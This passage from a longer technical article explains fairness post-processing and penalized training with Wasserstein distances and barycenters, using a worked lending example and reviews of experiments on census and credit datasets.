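3. Replace $s$ with the reference's score at that rank.

As a formula, the new score is

$$s' = Q_R\big(F_a(s)\big).$$

The group B applicant with a score of 0.3 has a rank of 0.75, because three quarters of group B score 0.3 or less. If the reference is the W1 barycenter, which here is group A's distribution, the score at that rank is 0.6. If it is the W2 barycenter, the score is 0.525.

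| Rank within the group | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Group B, original | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both groups, W1 barycenter | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Both groups, W2 barycenter | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.75 |

Across all applicants, scores change by an average of 0.05 with the W1 barycenter and 0.075 with the W2 barycenter. These averages equal $D$ for the two references because rank matching gives the smallest average change that makes each group match the reference.

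No applicant overtakes another in their own group, but the order between groups changes. The group B applicant who originally scored 0.3 now ranks above the group A applicant who originally scored 0.4.

### Ties and calibration data

The rule can fail to match a group to the reference when many people in the group share a score. If the lowest-scoring half of a group all have a score of 0.2, each of them has rank 0.5. The rule then gives all of them the reference's median, and nobody in the group receives the reference's lower scores. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) solves this by adding a tiny random number to every score before ranking it, for example one between −0.00001 and 0.00001. The tied people then get ranks spread between 0 and 0.5, and the group matches the reference. However, two people in the same group with the same original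 score can receive different adjusted scores by chance.

Their algorithm estimates the ranks and the reference from a calibration sample of people from each group. It uses one half of the sample to find ranks and the other half to build the reference. Most of the computation is sorting each group's scores, which happens only once. Adjusting a new applicant's score then only requires finding its position in a sorted list. The sample doesn't need to include outcomes, so a lender can calibrate on recent applicants whose loans are years from maturity.

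Chzhen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any model and any population. If the smaller of two groups has $N$ people in the calibration data, the largest gap in approval rates at any threshold is, in expectation, at most

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N + 1}}.$$

With 10,000 people this is 6 percentage points. With 400 it is 30 points, which guarantees very little for a small minority.

Jiang and colleagues use a coarser version of rank matching. They divide each group's scores by rank into 100 equal bins and give everyone in a bin the top score of the corresponding bin in the reference.

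### Squared error favours the W2 barycenter

The W1 barycenter requires less total movement, and Jiang and colleagues recommend it because it changes the fewest decisions when every threshold is equally likely. It is not necessarily the most accurate choice, because they count changes from the model's existing decisions, and a changed decision may correct a mistake or create one.

Chzhen and colleagues asked instead which predictions have the smallest mean squared error among all those with the same distribution in every group. Let $f^*$ be the best possible prediction of an outcome from a person's features and group, and let $g$ be any other prediction. The part of the outcome that nobody can predict adds the same amount to the error of both, so the extra error from using $g$ is the average of $(f^* - g)^2$. Provided the predictions have a density in each group, the smallest extra error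 is

$$\min_{g \text{ fair}} E\big(f^* - g\big)^2 = \min_R \sum_a p_a \, W_2^2(S_a, R),$$

where $S_a$ is now the distribution of $f^*$ in group $a$. The distribution that achieves the minimum is the W2 barycenter, and the best fair prediction comes from matching ranks to it.

A fair rule replaces $f^*$ with a new prediction for each person in group $a$, and the new predictions follow the same distribution $R$ in every group. The rule is therefore a transport plan from $S_a$ to $R$, so the average squared change in predictions within group $a$ can't be less than $W_2^2(S_a, R)$. Rank matching achieves this minimum in every group, so the best fair rule uses rank matching with the $R$ that minimizes the weighted sum of $W_2^2(S_a, R)$ over groups.

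Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, proved the same theorem independently. They also extended the result to other fairness rules that depend only on how predictions are distributed in each group, such as a limit on how much the groups' average predictions may vary. Under each rule, the increase in prediction error due to fairness is the smallest weighted average of squared Wasserstein-2 distances between the groups' original distributions and ones that the rule allows.

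The theorem describes the ideal model $f^*$, but a lender has only an estimate of it. If the lender's scores are calibrated within groups, the same calculation still applies to any adjustment based on score and group. The original scores then have a mean squared error of 0.194. Moving both groups to the W2 barycenter raises the error to 0.202, and moving them to the W1 barycenter raises it to 0.205.

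On US census data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues used their EquiPy package to adjust a model of log income with the W2 barycenter. Before the adjustment, the largest distance between an ethnic group's predictions and the pooled distribution was 0.437. Aligning the groups' distributions raised the mean squared error from 0.544 to 0.552, about 1.5%.

### What the adjustment does to total pay

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate their result with a model that predicts market salaries. With two groups, each candidate's fair salary is a weighted average of their own predicted salary and that of the candidate with the same rank in the other group. If the majority makes up 75% of candidates, and the model predicts \$60,000 for the majority candidate and \$40,000 for the minority candidate, both receive \$55,000.

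The paper points out that this pair now costs the employer \$110,000 instead of \$100,000. But a typical workforce would have three majority employees for each minority employee, and those four cost \$220,000 both before and after the change. In general, the W2 barycenter has the same average as the population, so total pay stays the same if the employer hires from the groups in proportion to their shares of the population.

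### Counting decisions or counting their cost

The difference between the two barycenters also has an interpretation in terms of loans. Suppose the lender's costs make it worthwhile to approve anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds $t$. In suitable units, approving an applicant with a true chance $s$ is worth $s - t$, so a wrong decision about this applicant costs $|s - t|$. If the lender replaces $s$ with $s'$, the decision is wrong only when $t$ falls between the two numbers. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the cost is

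$$\left| \int_s^{s'} |s - t| \, dt \right| = \tfrac{1}{2}(s' - s)^2.$$

Moving a score from $s$ to $s'$ changes the decision with probability $|s' - s|$, and minimizing that probability leads to the W1 barycenter. The average loss from changed decisions grows with the square of the movement, because reversing a close call loses little but a large adjustment also reverses decisions that weren't close. Minimizing this loss leads to the W2 barycenter. The lender should prefer the W1 barycenter if every reversal is equally unwelcome, for example because each one needs a manual review. It should prefer the W2 barycenter if it cares about losses on loans and its scores are accurate.

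### The most accurate fair decisions

A lender that only makes yes-or-no decisions at a known threshold can require equal score distributions across groups and be as accurate as if it required only equal approval rates at that threshold. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, prove this for predicted probabilities that are continuously distributed over an interval in each group. In that case, the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity is the best fair regression with a threshold of ½.

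To approve equal shares of every group as accurately as possible, a lender approves the top-ranked applicants in each group and must decide how far down the ranking to go. At rank $u$, a share $p_a$ of the applicants belongs to group $a$, and these applicants repay with probability $Q_a(u)$, so the overall share that repays is $\sum_a p_a Q_a(u)$. Approving the applicants at rank $u$ improves accuracy if this share is above one half. The sum is the W2 barycenter's score at rank $u$, so the lender should stop where that score falls below one half.

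With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, the lender's original decisions are correct for 71.25% of applicants. The W2 barycenter's scores exceed 0.5 only at the top two ranks, so the best fair rule approves the top half of each group and is correct for 68.75%. This rule approves group A applicants with original scores of at least 0.6 and group B applicants with original scores of at least 0.3.

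The same argument works for other costs. Among applicants at the third of the four ranks, 52.5% repay, so a lender that needs a 55% chance of repayment to break even loses money by approving them. The W1 barycenter gives them all a score of 0.6, which hides this loss.

Gaucher and colleagues also show that the loss of accuracy can't exceed the average change in scores caused by moving to the W2 barycenter. For the lender, the loss is 2.5 percentage points and the bound is 7.5.

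They extend the theorem to measures such as the F1-score, which people often use when one outcome is rare because it ignores correct rejections. Only the threshold changes. With $S'$ for the adjusted score, the best threshold $\theta$ solves

$$\theta \, P(Y = 1) = E\big[\max(S' - \theta, 0)\big].$$

For the lender's applicants, $\theta$ is about 0.34, so maximizing the F1-score means approving the top three quarters of each group.

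### Other ways to measure error

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* that rank matching remains optimal for a broad class of error measures. The main condition is that higher original predictions should pair with higher adjusted ones. The error measure then affects only the reference, which the developer can find one rank at a time by choosing the value with the smallest expected error across the groups.

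Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for predicted probabilities, leads to the same weighted mean at each rank as squared error does. The mean must be taken over probabilities, so if a model outputs log-odds, they need to be converted to probabilities before averaging and converted back afterward. For example, suppose 75% of people are in a group with a probability of 0.9 at some rank, and the other 25% are in a group with a probability of 0.1 at that rank. The correct average is 0.7, whereas averaging the log-odds and converting the result to a probability would give 0.75.

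The score that minimizes absolute error at a given rank is the median of all outcomes that people at that rank might have, with groups weighted by their frequency. Feng and colleagues show that when outcomes are noisy, these medians generally differ from the W1 barycenter, even though absolute error and the barycenter both involve absolute differences. The medians usually have no closed formula.

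In the salary example, at the rank where the predictions are \$60,000 for the 75% majority and \$40,000 for the minority, the weighted median of the predictions is \$60,000. If actual salaries are normally distributed around the predictions with a standard deviation of \$10,000, the median of the mixture is about \$56,200. As the noise increases, the median approaches the weighted mean of \$55,000. The best reference for absolute error therefore moves from the W1 barycenter towards the W2 barycenter as outcomes become harder to predict.

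| What the developer wants to minimize | Best common score at each rank |
|---|---|
| Expected share of changed decisions, uniform threshold | weighted median (W1 barycenter) |
| Mean squared error | weighted mean (W2 barycenter) |
| Cross-entropy of predicted probabilities | weighted mean (W2 barycenter) |
| Wrong yes-or-no decisions | weighted mean, then a threshold of ½ |
| Mean absolute error with noisy outcomes | median of the mixed outcomes, usually without a formula |

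When there is no formula, Feng and colleagues fit a separate predictor for each group and then choose the common quantile function that minimizes error on the observed outcomes. Unlike plain rank matching, this step needs outcome data.

### Moving part of the way

A lender may be willing to accept some remaining difference between groups. Chzhen and Schreuder set the target relative to the original model, in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020). They measure unfairness by the weighted average of squared Wasserstein-2 distances to the W2 barycenter and allow a share $\alpha$ of the original amount to remain. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, restate the solution. It is the geometric repair described earlier, with every score moving a fraction $1 - \sqrt{\alpha}$ of the way to its fully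 adjusted value:

$$s_{\alpha} = \sqrt{\alpha} \, s + (1 - \sqrt{\alpha}) \, s'.$$

The square root appears because the measure squares distances, so the lender can cut a squared distance to a quarter by halving the distance. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) places each group's distribution at the same point on the path to the barycenter, but uses a fairness constraint based on a causal model.

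The extra squared error is $(1 - \sqrt{\alpha})^2$ times the cost of full adjustment, so the early steps are cheap and the last ones expensive:

| Share of unfairness that remains, $\alpha$ | How far scores move towards the barycenter | Share of the full accuracy cost | $W_1$ between the lender's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 9% | 0.141 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 0.1 |
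| 0.1 | 68% | 47% | 0.063 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Because this measure squares the distances, it would show half the unfairness removed for 9% of the accuracy loss, even though the average gap in approval rates, $W_1$, would have fallen by only 29%, from 20 percentage points to about 14. Anyone comparing such results needs to know whether the measure squares the distances.

### Shrinking, trimming or capping the gaps

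The limit that Wang and colleagues place on the distance between groups is absolute, and the best way to meet it depends on which Wasserstein distance the lender uses. With two groups and squared error, the best adjustment leaves the weighted average of the two scores at each rank unchanged and reduces only the gap between them. The extra error is

$$p_A \, p_B \times \text{average of } (\text{reduction in the gap})^2,$$

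where the average runs over all ranks. Wang and colleagues derive the best reductions for three distances:

- **Wasserstein-1:** take the same amount off every gap, and close the gaps that are smaller than this amount. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- **Wasserstein-2:** multiply every gap by the same factor, as Chzhen and Schreuder do.
- **Wasserstein-∞**, which is the largest gap at any rank: cap the gaps that exceed the limit and leave the rest alone.

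For the lender, the original gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the results when each limit is half the original distance.

| Limit | Remaining gaps | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1 \le 0.1$ | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.175, 0.375, 0.575, 0.775 | 0.175, 0.275, 0.375, 0.675 | 0.0019 |
| $W_2 \le 0.106$ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.1875, 0.375, 0.5625, 0.775 | 0.1375, 0.275, 0.4125, 0.675 | 0.0021 |
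| $W_\infty \le 0.15$ | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.2, 0.3875, 0.5625, 0.7875 | 0.1, 0.2375, 0.4125, 0.6375 | 0.0013 |

Reducing any gap by 0.01 lowers $W_1$ by the same amount. Squared error grows disproportionately with the size of a reduction, so spreading the reduction evenly meets a $W_1$ limit with the least squared error. This eliminates the smallest gap and shrinks the largest by the smallest proportion. The group B applicants who were furthest behind their group A counterparts are still 0.2 behind. A Wasserstein-∞ limit is better suited to a lender that worries most about these applicants, because it halves the largest gap, although it leaves the scores of the lowest-ranked applicants unchanged.

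The $W_1$ and $W_2$ adjustments in the table both leave a $W_1$ of 0.1, but the $W_1$ adjustment has the smaller error. This contradicts a claim in the EquiPy paper. The package lets users keep a chosen share of the original scores, which multiplies every gap by that share. Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe the result as the most accurate one under a limit on their unfairness measure. That measure uses $W_1$, and soft-thresholding is more accurate under a limit on $W_1$. This proportional shrinking is most accurate under a limit on $W_2$.

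If the lender instead wants to change as few decisions as possible, a $W_1$ limit doesn't determine which gaps to close. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a group any distance along any shortest path to the $W_1$ barycenter is optimal. The lender could raise group B's scores to 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which closes the gaps for the lower half, or to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which mostly helps the upper half. Both options reduce $W_1$ to 0.1 and change an expected 2.5% of all decisions, so the lender has to decide which applicants should benefit.

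With three or more groups, Wang and colleagues generally have to compute the adjustment numerically. A simpler but stricter method keeps each group's distance from a shared reference, the W2 barycenter, to at most half the limit set for pairs of groups, so no two groups can be further apart than that limit. Limiting the distances between pairs directly can leave some groups' scores almost unchanged. In a simulation with groups of 20%, 30% and 50%, halving the largest distance moved the smallest group's scores almost three times as far as the largest group's.

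### Income predictions in California

Wang and colleagues tested their method on the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. Their California sample contained 207,019 adults with a positive income. A gradient-boosting model predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, occupation and working hours. The adjustment defined the groups by race, which was not one of the model's features.

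They fitted the model on 40% of the data, learned the adjustment on another 30% and tested it on the rest. Before adjustment, the $W_1$ distance between the predictions for white and non-white adults was 0.187. The predictions are logarithms of income, so predicted incomes at equal ranks differed by roughly 20% on average. The model explained 58.2% of the variation in log income ($R^2 = 0.5817$).

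Aiming for full parity (identical distributions) reduced the distance on the test data by more than 90%, and $R^2$ fell by 0.0078. With a limit of about half the original distance, the distance fell by about half, and the loss of accuracy was 61.6% smaller than with full parity. With the Wasserstein-2 version, the loss was 61.4% smaller.

These percentages are somewhat lower than the formula for squared error predicts. Shrinking every gap by just over half should avoid about 73% of the loss in accuracy. One reason is that converting scores to estimated ranks and back loses some accuracy even when the groups barely move. At the loosest limit that still triggered an adjustment, $R^2$ was already 0.0008 below the original, about a tenth of the total loss. Wang and colleagues warn against attributing all of this difference to fairness.

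A second analysis compared white, black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of this sample, but the largest distance was between black and Asian adults at every limit. An auditor who compared each minority only with the majority would have missed it. Aiming for full parity reduced the largest Wasserstein-2 distance from 0.279 to 0.082 and lowered $R^2$ by 0.0099.

The remaining distance comes from learning ranks on one sample and applying them to another. The study used a single random split of the data and no survey weights, so its exact figures describe this sample, not California's population. Adjusting the scores reduced accuracy only slightly. The reduction would be larger in a population where group membership, or features closely tied to it, explained more of the differences in income.

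### Several attributes at once

A lender that wants parity by both sex and age can treat each combination as a group, but some combinations may have very few people. EquiPy instead corrects for one attribute at a time. For example, it first moves women's and men's scores to a common distribution, then does the same for younger and older people. Fernandes Machado and colleagues state that this gives the same result as correcting for all combinations together, regardless of the order of the attributes.

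The claim fails when attributes interact. Suppose young women and older men all score 0.8, older women and young men all score 0.2, and the four combinations are equally common. Half of each sex and half of each age group score 0.8, so correcting for sex or age changes nothing. The package's measure of unfairness, which adds up the distances for each attribute, is zero, even though a threshold of 0.5 approves every young woman and no young man. An auditor can detect the problem by computing $D$ with the four combinations as groups.

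### Models with several outputs

A similar problem arises when a model gives each person more than one score. Li and colleagues use the example of a college that predicts how likely each applicant is to accept an offer and how likely they are to complete the degree. Each score may have the same distribution in two groups even though the combinations of scores differ. In their illustration, the college admits applicants who score above 0.45 for accepting and above 0.6 for completing. Only one group has members who meet both conditions, so the college admits no one from the other group.

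Adjusting each score separately can't fix this, because each is already fair on its own. The lender's rank-matching rule doesn't work here either, because pairs of scores have no natural order from lowest to highest. Li and colleagues instead use the general definition to look for the transport plan that moves whole combinations of scores to a W2 barycenter with the least squared movement.

Finding that barycenter exactly takes too long in general, so the method approximates it. It computes the best transport plan between every two groups and uses these plans to find each person's counterparts in every group. The person's new position is the average of the counterparts' positions, weighted by group frequency. The weighted average of squared distances from the groups to the resulting distribution is at most twice the smallest possible value. The method then moves each group onto this distribution.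 For people outside the calibration data, it averages the adjusted scores of people with similar original scores in the same group.

In tests on celebrity photographs and chest X-rays, this method was fairer at the same accuracy than adjusting each output separately. But it needs more data. Li and colleagues' error bound depends on how closely a sample of scores resembles the full distribution, and beyond four outputs, each additional output increases the sample size needed for a close match.

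## Training a model with the distance as a penalty

Rank matching needs data on an applicant's group to adjust their score. A developer who controls the training can instead add the Wasserstein-1 distance to the quantity that training minimizes, so that the model learns both to predict outcomes and to keep the groups' scores similar. The finished model can then score applicants without data on their group.

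### The penalized objective

Jiang and colleagues added the penalty to logistic regression, which gives person $i$ the score

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot w_i}}.$$

Here $w_i$ lists the person's features, $\theta$ lists the model's coefficients, and $\theta \cdot w_i$ is the log-odds. Ordinary training looks for the coefficients with the lowest log loss $L(\theta)$, which is high when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. The penalized version minimizes

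$$J(\theta) = \alpha L(\theta) + (1 - \alpha)\,\beta \sum_a W_1(S_a, R),$$

where the reference $R$ is the W1 barycenter, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between accuracy and fairness. Jiang and colleagues tried values of 0 and 0.5 for $\alpha$. At 0 the log loss disappears from the objective. Accuracy then depends only on the starting point, which is an ordinary logistic regression, and on when the developer stops training.

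The sum does not weight the distances by group frequency, so $J$ does not penalize $D$ itself. Each distance is an average over a group's members, so if the lender has 750 applicants in group A and 250 in group B, changing one score in group B affects the penalty three times as much as the same change in group A. Multiplying each distance by $p_a$ would give every applicant the same influence.

### The gradient

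Training by gradient descent changes the coefficients in small steps, each in the direction that lowers $J$ fastest. This requires the derivative of $W_1$, which is itself the result of a search over transport plans. Jiang and colleagues show that the search causes no difficulty. A small change in the scores normally leaves the best pairing as it was, so the program can hold the pairing fixed while it differentiates the distances. If $T_{ij}$ is the share of the group that the best plan moves from score $s_i$ to reference score $r_j$, then

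$$\nabla_\theta W_1(S_a, R) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \, \mathrm{sign}(s_i - r_j) \, s_i (1 - s_i) \, w_i.$$

The sign shows whether the score is above or below its partner, and $s_i(1 - s_i)$ is how fast the score responds to a change in log-odds. The size of the gap doesn't appear, so a score 0.3 below its partner gets no extra pull compared with one 0.1 below.

Suppose the lender's model has a coefficient for membership of group B, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in the group. The reference is group A's original distribution, and all four group B scores lie below their partners. These scores have response rates of 0.09, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24, which average 0.175. Raising the coefficient by 0.1 therefore lowers $W_1$ by about 0.0175.

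If the lender keeps raising the coefficient, the distance reaches its minimum when group B's log-odds have risen by 0.98. The group's scores are then 0.229, 0.4, 0.533 and 0.8, and $W_1$ has fallen from 0.2 to 0.024. Rank matching would bring it to zero because it can move each score separately, whereas each coefficient in a logistic regression moves many scores at once.

Once the scores are sorted, the best pairing of $N_a$ scores with $\bar{N}$ reference scores has at most about $N_a + \bar{N}$ pairs, so computing the gradient takes linear time and sorting is the slower part. Jiang and colleagues report an average of about 0.02 seconds per step. At that speed, their maximum of 80,000 steps takes about 27 minutes.

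### Training a group-blind model

In the group-blind variant, Jiang and colleagues remove group membership from the features $w_i$. Training still uses the group labels to calculate the penalty, but the finished model doesn't need them, which matters where the law restricts their use.

The penalty can now reduce the distance only through the remaining features. In a simulation in *findr*, one of six features averaged one unit higher outside the protected group and also had a real effect on default in both groups. As the penalty grew, the model relied less on this feature. Its coefficient shrank towards zero, while the others changed relatively little.

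### A fixed or a moving reference

The barycenter depends on the model's scores, which change during training. The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues lets a developer recompute the barycenter periodically, but in their experiments they computed it only once, at the start. Their models were therefore trained toward a kind of average of the original model's score distributions.

Suppose a training step lowers every score the lender gives group A by 0.01, which brings the two groups closer. If the reference is fixed at group A's original distribution, the sum of the two distances rises from 0.2 to 0.21, because group A has moved away from the reference. If the lender recomputes the barycenter, it moves down with group A and the sum falls to 0.19. This fixed reference therefore discourages changes to the majority's scores and leaves most of the adjustment to the minority.

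If the program recomputes the reference at each step but treats it as a constant within the step, the penalty still moves only group B's scores toward the reference, because group A's distribution always matches it exactly. For the penalty to move both groups' scores, the gradient has to include the effect of the scores on the reference.

But a moving reference makes it easier for a useless model to get a low penalty. If the lender gives everyone a score of 0.5, the recomputed barycenter is also at 0.5 and the penalty is zero. With the fixed reference, each group would be 0.2 away from it, for a total penalty of 0.4, twice the original.

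### The 2019 experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested their methods on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | income above $50,000 | four, by race and sex |
| German Credit | 1,000 people | good or bad credit risk | two, aged up to 30 and over 30 |
| Bank Marketing | 41,188 people | subscribes to a term deposit | five, by age |
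| Communities & Crime | 1,994 communities | crime rate above the 70th percentile | eight, by racial makeup |

The eight groups in the crime data seem to come from splitting the communities at the median for each of four racial categories. If so, every community belongs to four groups at once, but the derivation of the barycenter assumes that groups don't overlap.

There were three baselines besides an unconstrained logistic regression. One, adapted from Hardt and colleagues, shifts all the scores in a group by a constant to equalize approval rates at a threshold of 0.5. The other two train a linear model with approval rates constrained to be nearly equal, one at a single threshold and the other at 21. The rank-matching methods use either the barycenter or the pooled distribution.

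The table gives the error rate at a threshold of 0.5, followed by the sum of the $W_1$ distances between all pairs of groups. This sum is not weighted by group frequency, and neither are the paper's other disparity measures, so none of the paper's results is a value of $D$.

| Method | Adult | German Credit | Bank Marketing | Communities & Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14.2%, 0.806 | 24.8%, 0.103 | 9.4%, 0.610 | 11.6%, 7.649 |
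| Constant shift per group | 16.5%, 1.058 | 24.8%, 0.045 | 9.7%, 1.057 | 32.1%, 2.679 |
| Constraint at one threshold | 20.5%, 0.166 | 31.8%, 0.149 | 10.5%, 0.076 | 28.9%, 2.003 |
| Constraints at 21 thresholds | 21.9%, 0.203 | 30.6%, 0.021 | 10.5%, 0.184 | 30.3%, 1.628 |
| $W_1$ penalty | 19.9%, 0.044 | 30.6%, 0.003 | 11.4%, 0.050 | 31.3%, 0.039 |
| $W_1$ penalty, group-blind | 23.0%, 0.023 | 30.6%, 0.010 | 11.4%, 0.018 | 31.3%, 0.051 |
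| Rank matching, barycenter | 17.4%, 0.042 | 25.8%, 0.023 | 10.0%, 0.062 | 32.1%, 0.680 |
| Rank matching, pooled | 16.5%, 0.059 | 24.8%, 0.025 | 9.7%, 0.063 | 32.1%, 0.822 |

One of the two penalized models has the lowest disparity on every dataset. The constant shift shows why a single threshold is a poor target, because it increased the summed disparity on Adult and Bank Marketing. Even at its target threshold of 0.5, it only reduced the disparity on Adult from 0.413 to 0.327.

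On Bank Marketing and Communities & Crime, however, both constrained models made fewer errors than the penalized models, though with more disparity. On Adult, rank matching to the barycenter did better than the group-aware penalty on both measures in the table, with an error rate of 17.4% compared with 19.9%. The Adult results therefore give a lender that is allowed to use group membership little reason to prefer the penalty.

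### How accurate were the penalized models?

On the German Credit, crime and bank datasets, the penalized models probably made the same decision for almost everyone. About 30% of the borrowers are bad risks, about 30% of the communities count as high-crime, and about 11% of the bank's customers subscribed, so always predicting the more common outcome would give error rates of about 30%, 30% and 11%. The penalized models' error rates are 30.6%, 31.3% and 11.4%. Making the same decision for almost everyone would also explain why their disparities at a threshold of 0.5 are 0.001 or less.

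On Adult, about 24% of people earn more than $50,000, so predicting that nobody does gives an error rate of about 24%. The group-blind model is barely better, at 23.0%, while the group-aware model is clearly better, at 19.9%.

Jiang and colleagues chose the settings for each method by the lowest summed disparity, which favours models like these because a constant score has no disparity. The table therefore shows how far the penalty can reduce disparity, but not how much a moderate penalty worsens predictions. They suggest stopping training early to control the trade-off, and plot one example for Bank Marketing.

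It also reports the error averaged over 100 evenly spaced thresholds, which it describes as more robust. By this measure, the model constrained at one threshold beat the unconstrained model on Bank Marketing, 11.0% to 13.8%, even though it made more errors at a threshold of 0.5. But the averaged error is essentially the average distance between a person's score and their outcome of 0 or 1, which rewards overconfidence. For an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, an accurate score of 0.7 has an expected averaged error of 42%, while a score of 1 has only 30%. A fair model can therefore look more accurate just because its scores are more extreme.

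Small differences on German Credit mean little, because the test set has only 330 people. The gap between 24.8% and 25.8% is about three people. The paper's standard deviations of 0.0001 or less can't include the variation between test sets, which is about 2.4 percentage points for an error rate of 25%.

### A penalty for credit-risk models

The credit-risk method *findr*, from August 2026, uses a more flexible model. It adds a linear part, whose coefficients a lender can read, to a neural network that captures only what the linear part can't. The result is the log-odds of default. Training minimizes

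$$L(\theta) + \lambda \, W_1(S_A, S_B),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no shared reference to compute or update, and the gradient acts on both groups. With two groups and fixed frequencies, $D$ is a constant multiple of this distance for the pooled distribution or either barycenter, so penalizing one is the same as penalizing the other with a different $\lambda$.

The paper also defines versions of the penalty that compare only people with the same outcome. Its main results use the equalized-odds version, which adds the distance between the groups' defaulters to the distance between their non-defaulters. These results are therefore evidence about $W_1$ penalties in general, not about strong demographic parity, although the other versions led to similar conclusions about the models.

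The tests used eight public credit datasets and compared borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. AUC measures how well the scores separate defaulters from non-defaulters, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Borrowers | Aged 25 or under | AUC without penalty | AUC with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 19.0% | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 30,000 | 12.9% | 0.774 | 0.774 |
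| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 2.0% | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Vehicle Car Loan | 233,154 | 22.8% | 0.641 | 0.611 |
| MyHome Loan | 7,000 | 7.0% | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Thomas Loan | 1,225 | 7.7% | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| UK Credit | 30,000 | 19.8% | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 11.5% | 0.587 | 0.587 |

A weak penalty barely reduced AUC on most datasets, but a strong one could bring it close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. At $\lambda = 1$, AUC fell to 0.665 on the Taiwan data and to 0.513 on the vehicle loans. An ordinary neural network with the same penalty did worse on the vehicle loans, where its AUC fell from 0.638 to 0.500 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

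AUC alone can also hide changes in fairness. On the Taiwan data, the summed distance fell from about 0.08 to nearly zero at $\lambda = 2$, while the excess log loss rose from about 0.01 to 0.10. On PAKDD 2010, the distance started at only about 0.025, yet removing it caused one of the largest increases in log loss. The results for the smallest datasets are uncertain because their test sets contain few relevant cases. The Thomas Loan test set, for example, contains only about nine young defaulters.

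The same value of $\lambda$ can therefore be harmless on one dataset and destructive on another, so a developer has to try a range of values. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, say that fairness penalties in general perform inconsistently across tasks. They propose using the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence to measure the distance between distributions instead, and report a more stable trade-off between accuracy and fairness on four tabular datasets and one image dataset.

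### Correcting a finished model

Many lenders use boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees. A tree's output jumps from one value to another, so gradient descent can't adjust its splits. Franks and Miroshnikov leave the trained model $f$ as it is and learn a correction to it:

$$f_\theta(x) = f(x) - \sum_j \theta_j \, w_j(x).$$

Only the coefficients $\theta_j$ change, and the correction is smooth in them even if $f$ is not. The corrected model doesn't use group membership, and the lender can still explain its scores, because the explanation of the correction is a sum of simple parts. The paper tries three kinds of correction:

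- **Additive correction** adds a function of each feature to the score.
- **Tree rebalancing** changes the weights of 40 combinations of the model's trees.
- **Explanation rebalancing** changes how much each feature contributes to the score, as measured by its Shapley value (a standard way to divide a prediction among the features).

The penalty compares approval rates at many thresholds. An approval rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Franks and Miroshnikov therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve, $1/(1 + e^{-20(s - t)})$. A person whose score is 0.1 above the threshold counts as 88% approved. During training they penalize the squared gaps in these smoothed rates, but they report the final disparity as $W_1$.

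The corrections were compared with two other group-blind methods. The first rescales the model's inputs. The second matches ranks to the W2 barycenter and then trains a new model to predict the adjusted scores without using the group as an input.

No method was best on every dataset. On Adult, tree rebalancing and the rank-matching method did best. On Bank Marketing, where only 2,261 of 41,188 people belonged to the protected age group, tree rebalancing did worst because it overfitted the recorded outcomes. When Franks and Miroshnikov instead trained the corrections to stay close to the original model's scores, tree rebalancing did nearly as well as the rank-matching method. On COMPAS, which has few features, all the methods did about equally well.

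The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. On Adult, additive correction matched the rank-matching method on $W_1$ and log loss, but did no better than explanation rebalancing on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and AUC. These last two measures depend only on the order of the scores, so some of the improvement in $W_1$ may have come from squeezing the scores together.

Franks and Miroshnikov also trained neural networks from scratch with the same penalty. On Adult, the networks started out less accurate than the boosted trees. They lost little accuracy as disparity was reduced, but not little enough to make up for the initial gap. On Bank Marketing, the networks beat several of the corrections.

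*AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) also keeps the trained classifier but changes its inputs. An invertible neural network transforms each person's features before they reach the classifier, and is trained to reduce both the prediction error and a Wasserstein penalty on the scores. A group-blind version applies the same transformation to everyone. The penalty squares the distances and is approximated with the Sinkhorn method, which uses a table of all pairs of scores. For one-dimensional scores, sorting would give the exact distance with less computation.

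### Why small batches cause trouble

Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of people, and a penalty calculated on a batch can be badly wrong. Suppose two groups both have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, equally common, and a batch contains one random person from each group. The distance between the two people's scores averages 0.25, although the true distance between the groups is zero. Because the groups are already alike, training can reduce this false penalty only by moving everyone's scores closer together.

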